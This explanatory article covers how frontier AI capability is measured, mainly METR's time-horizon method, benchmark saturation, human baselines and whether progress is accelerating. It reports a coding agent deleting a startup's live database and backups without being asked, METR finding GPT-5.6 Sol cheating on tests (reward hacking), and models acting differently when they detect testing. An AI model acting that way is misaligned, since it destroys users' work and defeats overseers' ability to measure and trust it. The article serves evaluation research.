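# The growth of AI capability compared with human abilities, and what it says about real-world effects

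## Capability, performance, behaviour and effect

People often describe artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with human beings. A company might say that its model does work that takes an expert a day, or a newspaper might say that a chatbot is at the level of a schoolchild. Most of these comparisons are about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. But they can refer to different things: what a model could do, what it did on some test, what it tends to do when nobody has told it exactly how to proceed, or what changes for people once they use it. Evidence about one of these is often poor evidence about another, so it helps to separate them before measuring growth.

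### How developers make a frontier model

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model receives a vast amount of text and predicts, at each point, the next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody selects particular skills to teach at this stage. The model learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of programming because they help with prediction.

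The natural measure of pretraining is how well the model predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models on a version of this measure called perplexity. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the idea but objected that it leaves out at least half of what matters. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's graph despite being almost three years apart, so most of GPT-5.2's improvement must have come after pretraining.

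Much of that later training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. This suits work where a computer can check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Dwarkesh (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments where AI models learn to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel.

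An agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Software called a scaffold passes the model's output to the tools and feeds the results back to the model, repeating this until the job ends or the budget runs out. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains that an agent can search files, write code, use login keys and contact outside services. An agent's wrong guess can therefore become a command that a live system carries out, rather than just a wrong sentence in a chat.

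### How evaluators test one

Researchers usually measure AI performance with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. When the best systems all score near the maximum, the benchmark no longer separates them, which researchers call saturation. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a quiz on subjects from genetics to international law. The best model scored 43.9% when the quiz appeared in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and since 2024 all frontier models have scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores have almost no room to rise.

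Some testing happens before release. Developers run their own evaluations, publish the results in a document called a system card, and let some outsiders test the model too. The research organisation METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a typical routine. Evaluators connect the model to a scaffold and adjust the set-up on a small group of practice tasks to remove spurious failures. They then run every task in a larger test set six times, about 1,000 runs in all, and look for "reward hacks", where the agent got the score without doing the job as intended. The work takes at least one or two weeks.

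A result of this kind applies to one version of a model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Anthropic gave the UK government's AI Security Institute two successive checkpoints (saved versions) of the Mythos Preview model. The newer checkpoint was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks, which the older one had not done.

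### One agent, four notions

Take a coding agent at a small firm, whose user asks it to repair a fault that puts the wrong date on invoices.

Capability is what a system can do under favourable conditions, whether or not anybody has seen it do so. The agent has this capability if it could repair such faults given decent tools and instructions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system can do something if, and only if, it would reliably succeed if it "tried", but it is unclear what trying means for a model. Capabilities also can't be observed directly. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that evaluators observe only performance on specific tasks, and that each task draws on several capabilities at once.

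Performance is what a system achieved on a given task under given conditions. If the agent repaired the invoice fault in a test, with a certain scaffold and time limit, that is a fact about its performance.

Behaviour is what a system tends to do in a situation, including things nobody asked for. Suppose that, while working on the repair, the agent deletes a file the user never mentioned. The test may still record a complete success, because it checks only the date on the invoice.

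A real-world effect is a change in people, work or institutions that results from using a system. For example, a coding agent may save its user an hour, or the user may lose an afternoon reading the agent's code line by line and then tracking down the missing file.

Something very like this happened on April 24, 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the firm's live database and its backups in nine seconds. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reports that the agent had run into a mismatch in login credentials and deleted a storage volume to "fix" it, which no one had requested. When PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the model replied that it had guessed the deletion would touch only the rehearsal copy of the system. (The model generated that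 reply after the event, so it is weak evidence of what actually produced the command.)

Crane could not have predicted this from a coding benchmark score. The agent had the skill to issue the command, and the command worked. The damage was so great largely because of the setting. The cloud provider's software let one call wipe a volume without confirmation, the backups were on that same volume, and the agent's access key had broad permissions. Rental customers arrived to collect cars for which there was no booking record, and Crane spent hours rebuilding records from payment histories and emails. With a separate recent backup, the same behaviour might have disrupted the firm for only a morning.

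Some researchers now measure behaviour separately, as "propensity", using different mathematics from that used for ability. In the standard model of ability, the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as ability exceeds the difficulty of the task, so more ability always helps. But too little risk aversion leads an agent to delete files it does not understand, and too much makes it stop for permission at every line. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) therefore gives each test item a lower and an upper bound instead of a single difficulty. The method comes from *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which tried it on four traits, among them risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. When systems had similar capabilities but different propensities, their task performance differed in ways the researchers could predict, so performance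 scores also partly reflect behaviour.

### Where the inferences fail

Each step from one notion to the next is an inference. Inferring capability from performance fails when elicitation is poor, meaning that the evaluators' prompts, tools, computing or further training do not bring out what the model can do. Inferring behaviour from capability or test performance fails when the agent meets a situation that nobody tested. A model may also detect that it is being tested and act differently. Inferring a real-world effect from any of these fails when the setting changes the value of the result.

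McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of elicitation on scores by giving models far more computing than usual on each problem and letting them submit answers repeatedly. Raising the token limit from 64,000 to 5 million added about 12 percentage points on average on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions across many subjects. A tenfold increase produced a similar gain on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark where the limit was already high, nearly doubling it added 0.3 points. The old scores on the first two benchmarks had understated what the models could do.

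However, the correction can go too far. In half of their runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was right. Being able to resubmit then raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 25 points, compared with 9 without that feedback. A user who does not know the answer cannot give such feedback. The researchers also counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, and counting only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. The comparison across model generations seems safer. Newer models reached higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks, so a test with a small, fixed budget can miss part of the growth in capability.

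Good performance on a task also doesn't guarantee a real-world benefit, because people may have to check and correct the work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily, but that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct. If an agent takes two minutes to fix a fault that would take the user an hour, but the user needs 70 minutes to check the fix, the user loses time.

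People's impressions are not conclusive either. In informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, staff estimated that the latest model sped up their work by up to 12 times. METR, which spent weeks examining the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR discounted the polls because staff had answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

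### What "human level" leaves out

A human baseline is the set of results that a stated group of people achieved on the same tasks. A score of 22% means little without one, and the comparison is only as informative as the baseline itself. Even "superhuman" often means only beating the average human accuracy on the questions, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes, and the word doesn't specify which people were averaged.

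Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* shows how much a comparison between a model and humans can depend on how the human score is calculated. In 2025 Epoch AI invited around forty exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject experts to a competition at MIT. They worked in eight teams for four and a half hours on 23 problems, with internet access and a first prize of $1,000. The average team solved 19% of the problems and OpenAI's o4-mini-medium solved 22%, so the model appeared to have beaten the humans. But the eight teams together solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved, and by that measure the model did worse.

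Neither figure is quite fair. No team had an expert in every field, which lowers the average, while pooling gives the humans eight attempts to the model's one. The competition also had a larger share of research-level problems than the full benchmark. Reweighting for this changed the human figures to about 30% and 52%. Epoch AI settled on a baseline between 30% and 50% but openly doubted the method, because the same reweighting would have given the model 37%, when it actually scored 19% on the full benchmark. The comparison also depends on the time allowed, since the model needed 5 to 20 minutes per problem and people might have done much better with a week.

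The contest's result is now out of date. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had solved about 88% of the hardest tier, according to Digital Applied (2026), on a version corrected after an audit found errors in 42% of the original problems. The lesson about baselines still applies, because a claim of "human level" performance is incomplete unless it specifies which people are meant, how much time and which tools they had, and what reason they had to make an effort.

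Good evaluators specify which people they compare models with. METR's comparison group consists of professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average, who are asked to finish as quickly as possible. They start each task without knowing the project, so they resemble a new hire more than an established employee. Even then, individuals differ a lot. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that an error as large as the ordinary spread between people would change the time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications,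 how they were recruited and under what conditions they worked.

In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection that better reporting would not resolve. Psychologists calibrate a human test on a particular human population. An arithmetic score is informative about a ten-year-old because it correlates with other abilities among ten-year-olds, and we cannot assume that the same correlations hold in a model. The comparison is still useful, because a completed task counts whether a person or a model completes it, but the score alone cannot support claims that the model can do the other things a person with that score could do.

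### What models could do in late 2026

The laboratories' own figures from late 2026 are high, and they mostly measure performance. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. According to Lee, the best model scored 13.4% when that benchmark appeared in early 2025. Anthropic also found that the model could carry out loosely specified engineering work for days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for one kind of programming.

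Use is also growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, a quarter of the mathematics preprints posted in August 2026 acknowledged help from AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. This is evidence that mathematicians find the models worth using, but acknowledgements don't measure how much the models increase the amount or quality of mathematics.

How does the growth of AI compare with human abilities, and with the way people develop them? What can we predict from that comparison about the effects of AI in use, and about behaviour that no test has yet revealed?

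## The pace of growth measured in task length

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure the growth of AI on a human scale. It expresses a model's ability in hours of skilled human work, so models released many years apart can appear on the same chart. Ordinary benchmarks saturate too quickly for that comparison.

### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures the length of a task by how long it takes people. It uses 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute. Writing a program to convert data between two formats, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool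 for testing share trades by a factor of 30 takes eight hours. The longest tasks take about 30 hours.

Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of these tasks, more than 800 in all, which took a total of 2,529 hours. Kwa and colleagues defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 21 tasks without a human time, they estimated the length themselves.

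Next, each model attempts every task about eight times, and each attempt counts as either a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a scale, the pass mark is roughly the level the professionals reached. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks. METR weights each task by one over the square root of the size of its family, so a family of sixteen near-identical tasks counts as four.

Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. The last step is to fit a curve to this decline:

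P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b is a slope that sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software finds the values of h and b that make the observed successes and failures most probable. The resulting logistic curve runs from almost certain success on very short tasks to almost certain failure on very long ones. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two is as large a step as going from ten hours to twenty.

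Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. On a 4-hour task the two logarithms cancel, and the formula gives a success rate of 50%. A 1-hour task is two halvings shorter, so b(log₂ h − log₂ t) is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the predicted success rate is 77%. On a 16-hour task it is 23%. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.31 halvings, so the 80% horizon is 4 hours halved 2.31 times, or about 48 minutes. A model with the same 4-hour horizon but a slope of 0.4 would have an 80% horizon of only 22 minutes.

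The gap in the first example is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

### The estimates from March 2025 to November 2026

METR plots the horizons of successive frontier models against their release dates. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, so horizons have grown by a roughly constant factor each year, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time. A doubling time of d months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year, which is about 3.3 for seven months and about 10 for 3.6 months. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, so shortening it by a few months can greatly increase growth over a year or two.

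The first version of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) estimated that AI's task horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In the current version, the horizon is 2 seconds for GPT-2 and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released six years later. The doubling time is 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

Kwa and colleagues also reviewed 63 failed attempts to see why the models had improved. Repeating actions that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by the later model o1. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early. The comparison is rough, since o1 was failing at harder tasks.

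In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised suite of 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the uncertainty about strong models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while that of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. Lower estimates for earlier models and higher ones for later models steepened the trend, so the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, even though both trends were fitted to mostly the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

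Models soon exceeded what this suite could reliably measure as well. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) therefore used new, harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the tasks with checkable answers, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America, the update also had more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgment, where models did worse.

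| Task suite | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 170 tasks | 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| New tasks of November 2026 | latest estimate | 3.6 months | 10 times |

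The second row uses the old estimates for models from before 2023, because METR did not retest those models. It is hard to tell from this table whether the doubling time is really shrinking, since the tasks changed along with the models and the answer depends on the starting year.

Forecasts depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their long-run trend and expected the horizon to reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If a horizon of 27 hours kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would pass 167 hours in nine or ten months, in the second half of 2027.

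### When a model outgrows the tasks

METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to estimate the length at which it fails half the time, and strong models fail few of the tasks in the suite. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, had a central estimate of about 12 hours, but Lee reports a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is well beyond the length of the longest task in the suite, so it depends on extrapolating the fitted curve beyond the data.

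In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) re-estimated Opus 4.6's horizon after changing the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this strictly improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures at easy tasks make the logistic curve slope more gently, so it crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can drop more steeply, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

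A handful of tasks can also change the measured horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, and removing those tasks cut the Opus 4.6 horizon by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and the scores seemed legitimate. For most other models, removing the public tasks changed the horizon by only 5 to 10%.

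METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in its tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. METR normally counts runs with such cheating as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding those runs gave 71 hours, but it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Counting the runs as successes gave more than 270 hours.

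METR did not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was probably not far beyond its rivals, partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That may well be right, but METR needed the trend to interpret the model's measurement, so the model cannot also count as evidence for the trend. A measure of capability can also depend heavily on the model's behaviour. The same runs produced estimates that differ by a factor of more than twenty, and choosing between them means deciding what should count as doing the task.

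### Artificial tasks and a small group of people

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's results are almost useless for predicting whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He objects that many of the tasks are very unlike real work, and that METR's human completion times come from a tiny, biased sample of its peers.

METR accepts much of the first complaint. A program scores every task, which rules out work whose quality is a matter of opinion. The agent never has to deal with other agents, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. METR (2026), a January reply to critics by one of the paper's main authors, adds a problem that better design may not remove. If a program can score a task, developers could also use that task for reinforcement learning, so models are likely to be unusually good at the kind of task that fits in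 a benchmark.

METR disputes that the tidiness of its tasks undermines the trend. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. At a given length, models did worse on the messier tasks. But success rose at a similar rate on the more and less messy halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This is decent evidence that progress wasn't confined to the tidiest problems. It can't settle whether the same is true of real jobs, because even the messier half consisted of self-contained tasks with automatic scoring.

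The measured length of a task can depend heavily on who is timed. In a small experiment on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix issues than the staff who maintained it. The AI agents' success matched what the contractors' times would predict, and was worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a 4-hour horizon would correspond to roughly 13 to 48 minutes of work for someone who already knew the project.

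Witkin's complaint about the number of people has become more serious as models have improved. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and the lengths of the rest were estimates. In a March note, METR found that both the measured times and the estimates were noisy. About 80% of individual human attempts fell within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of four. In noisy data the largest values tend to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their listed lengths. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of the best models by around 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

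In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised the care that went into METR's tasks but said that human time is a flawed measure of difficulty. The measure holds up fairly well within METR's suite, where the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success. Elsewhere it sometimes fails. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price ought to reflect the hours it takes, yet price had no correlation with a model's success, according to METR's January reply, whose author does not know why. A time horizon is therefore meaningful only where someone has checked that longer tasks are harder for models.

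### What success half the time means

When the Mythos Preview result appeared, Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low and arbitrary threshold, and that reliability has always been the main weakness of generative AI. On this view, the suite still had plenty of room to measure progress, because evaluators could require success 80% or 95% of the time.

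METR usually answers that the threshold hardly affects the trend. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 204 days for 80% horizons and 207 days for 50% horizons. This is weaker support than it seems, because both figures come from the same two-parameter curve. METR conceded in its January reply that they are not fully independent, and that better performance on very hard tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon.

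Nobody has measured horizons at very high reliability. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero. Some jobs are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. In the worked example above, the formula gives a 98% horizon of under three minutes for a model with a 4-hour horizon, but that is too far from the data to trust the curve. So Marcus is right that the chart leaves reliable performance largely unmeasured.

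A 50% success rate can be an average over tasks with very different success rates. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users who could tell in advance which kind of task they had would find the model much more dependable than the 50% figure suggests, but this is hard to predict.

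It is still unclear why agents succeed less often at longer tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers the idea that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. The success rate would then halve each time the task's length increased by the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR tried a more flexible curve of the same family, and it predicted unseen results about as well as the logistic curve did.

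*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that curves of success rate against task length cannot show how agents fail within a task, and it examines repeated runs of the same tasks instead. Success could decline with length because errors pile up over time, or because longer tasks more often contain a step that the model can never do. Running the agent again will often help if it failed by chance, but not if it cannot do one of the steps. GPT-5 consistently failed a third of the tasks near its horizon, which suggests that steps it cannot do explain at least a large part of the decline.

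People fail at long tasks too, so some critics think METR's figures are too low. Of the 558 timed attempts at the longer tasks in the original suite, only 286 succeeded, although METR believes that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed success rate with a comparison to people, defining the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the human professionals. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The idea is reasonable, but the 1.9-month estimate is probably fragile because it depends on where the declining success rates of the model and the professionals cross. When the two curves are nearly parallel, a small error in either moves the crossing point a long way.

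### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, show that it is not always safe to treat equal multiples of task length as equal gains, even though they cover equal distances on a logarithmic chart. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models with item response theory, which examiners use to estimate how hard a question is from which pupils got it right. This gave each task a difficulty rating based on the AI results as well as the time humans take. They then estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time, whereas METR's formula assumes that it rises linearly with the logarithm of that time.

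For most task lengths the straight line was about right. Between 2 and 30 minutes, though, difficulty hardly rose, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes was only slightly harder for the models than one that takes 3. A slight improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from one end of this range to the other. This made going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look identical on the chart.

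Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted held-out results better than METR's approach on all twelve scores they used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which had to cross the flat stretch. Some of the new estimates for those models fell outside METR's published intervals.

This correction changes the overall picture surprisingly little. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' underlying ability scores without converting them into human time, the rescaled result was almost identical to METR's chart. METR's method may therefore track general software ability quite well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth either, but they warn about extending the scale. Tasks longer than the present ones may not keep to the straight line, and a new flat or steep stretch among them would change what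 a horizon such as 27 hours means.

### Why doubling times are sturdier than horizons

In late November 2026, ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis, treating the human completion times as uncertain. The time horizons were not very stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and counting failed human attempts as evidence that a task is long raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

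If the recorded human times for all tasks were too long by the same factor, every model's horizon would shrink by that factor. The trend line would move down, but its slope would stay the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the doubling time, and even then the effect is small over a long enough range. The horizon doubled nearly twelve times between GPT-2, at 2 seconds, and o3, at 110 minutes. If the longest tasks took half as long as recorded, one of those doublings would disappear and the doubling time would lengthen by about 9%.

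Over a short period the same error matters much more. Suppose the best measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours, which is four doublings. If the true endpoint is 8 hours, there were only three, and a doubling time estimated at 3.6 months should have been 4.8. Recent growth rates depend on long tasks, most of which METR has not timed people doing, and METR noted in its January reply that misjudging their lengths could distort the estimate of how fast models improved in 2025. Errors in task length could also hide some of the growth. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned its stronger professionals to the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

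The exact shape of the curve seems to matter less. In a discussion of *how to game the metr plot*, one reader questioned the logistic assumption, and another replied that many other curves give the same exponential trend. For Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to the choice, METR found that reasonable alternatives changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5, which is small compared with an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

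It seems fair to trust that time horizons on software tasks have grown several-fold a year since 2019, but to put much less weight on a 20% difference between two models' horizons. Projecting the growth forward is riskier. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four trend models fit the Time Horizon 1.1 data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

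### What a time horizon does not mean

METR explains that a 4-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, measured by how long it takes a person, not how long a model can work on its own. It adds that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Combining short tasks does not make a long one. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. An example of a long task in METR's sense is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to somebody who remembers what they have already tried.

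The figure also does not cover all work of that length. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. In its January reply, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the physical world at about 2 minutes. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculated horizons on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. It treats these horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the people, tasks and attempts available. A model's horizon also does not show that a company can hand over every shorter task. In October 2026, agents inside OpenAI completed only an estimated 35% of real research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

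Doubling the horizon may not double the amount of work that AI can take over. An agent that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure may take longer to fix. To estimate hours saved from a horizon, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing parts of the job themselves.

It also isn't clear what a very long horizon would mean. Most projects that take people months involve other people, while METR's original tasks are all self-contained. A model with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might do the whole job with no feedback. METR's January reply says that this question has no right answer at present, since none of the tasks in the suite involve going back and forth with a person.

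## Whether growth is accelerating

METR's estimates of the doubling time for AI time horizons have fallen from about seven months to between three and four, and many people call that acceleration. People also use the word when time horizons grow by more hours this year than last, which happens even if the doubling time is constant.

### Three patterns with one name

Suppose that a measured quantity starts at 1 and somebody reads it once a year.

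| Pattern | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Growth factor in each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger absolute steps | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 3, 2, 1.7, 1.5 |
| Steady exponential growth | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Rising growth rate | 1 | 2 | 5 | 15 | 60 | 2, 2.5, 3, 4 |

The steps get bigger in every row, even the first, where the growth rate is falling. Acceleration here means only a rising growth rate, as in the last row. The doubling time in that row shrinks from twelve months in the first year to six in the fourth.

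A rising growth rate gives reason to think that something has changed in how developers make progress, while steady exponential growth does not. Steady growth can still be hard to keep up with, since an increase from 8 hours to 16 may matter far more to an employer than an increase from 1 hour to 2.

### Lewis's argument about scales

This definition assumes a quantity whose growth rate means something. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability is not such a quantity.

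Any claim about speed needs a scale with equal units. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20°C to 30°C, so it makes sense to ask whether a room is warming faster than before. Claims about doubling also need a true zero, which Celsius lacks, so 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C.

The second premise is that no measure of AI has equal units of capability. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but the scores don't show that they are 50% better. Chess ratings have consistent units, but they measure the odds of beating an opponent, and most work has no opponent. Time horizons are measured in minutes of human work, which have equal units and a zero. However, Lewis suspects that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, so steady gains in ability would show up as exponential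 growth in minutes. Treating minutes as capability itself would also imply, oddly, that the upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) was a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

The claim that AI is accelerating therefore describes the measure used. A model that scores higher on a decent test is probably better, but how much better it appears to be depends on the measure.

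Scores on Humanity's Last Exam show how much the choice of scale matters. In the benchmark's paper, Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% on the full set in early 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026. The table gives both scores as percentages and in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The last column shows a hypothetical score after a second gain of the same size in log-odds.

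| | Early 2025 | November 2026 | Hypothetical next score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 8% | 74.2% | 99.0% |
| Gain in percentage points | | 66.2 | 24.8 |
| Log-odds | −2.44 | 1.06 | 4.56 |
| Gain in log-odds | | 3.50 | 3.50 |

If the second gain took as long as the first, progress would appear to slow by more than half in percentage points but stay at the same pace in log-odds. Nothing in the data favors either scale. The two actual scores are also not quite comparable, because Fable 5.2 had tools and the models of early 2025 did not. Using Lee's higher starting figure of 13.4% would make the rise smaller on both scales.

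The argument seems right if the question is about general capability, but it is less persuasive for someone who cares about the measured quantity itself. For example, a firm that wants long programming jobs done can reasonably ask whether the length of job that models complete is growing faster than before, whatever that implies about intelligence.

### Do unlike measures bend together?

Comparing several measures offers a good reply to Lewis. A distorted scale can make a steady trend look as if it bends, but the bend appears when models reach a particular point on that scale. If several measures built in different ways all bend within the same few months, separate distortions are an unlikely explanation.

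One of these measures is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines about 50 benchmarks into one number for each model. Its formula resembles the one for time horizons:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is a slope that sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, so the two models are 3 units apart. Epoch AI fits the values for all models and benchmarks together, which lets it compare models that never took the same tests. The numbering is a convention, and GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 when Epoch AI changed the scale. On an index like this, steady progress appears as a straight line, which steepens if progress accelerates.

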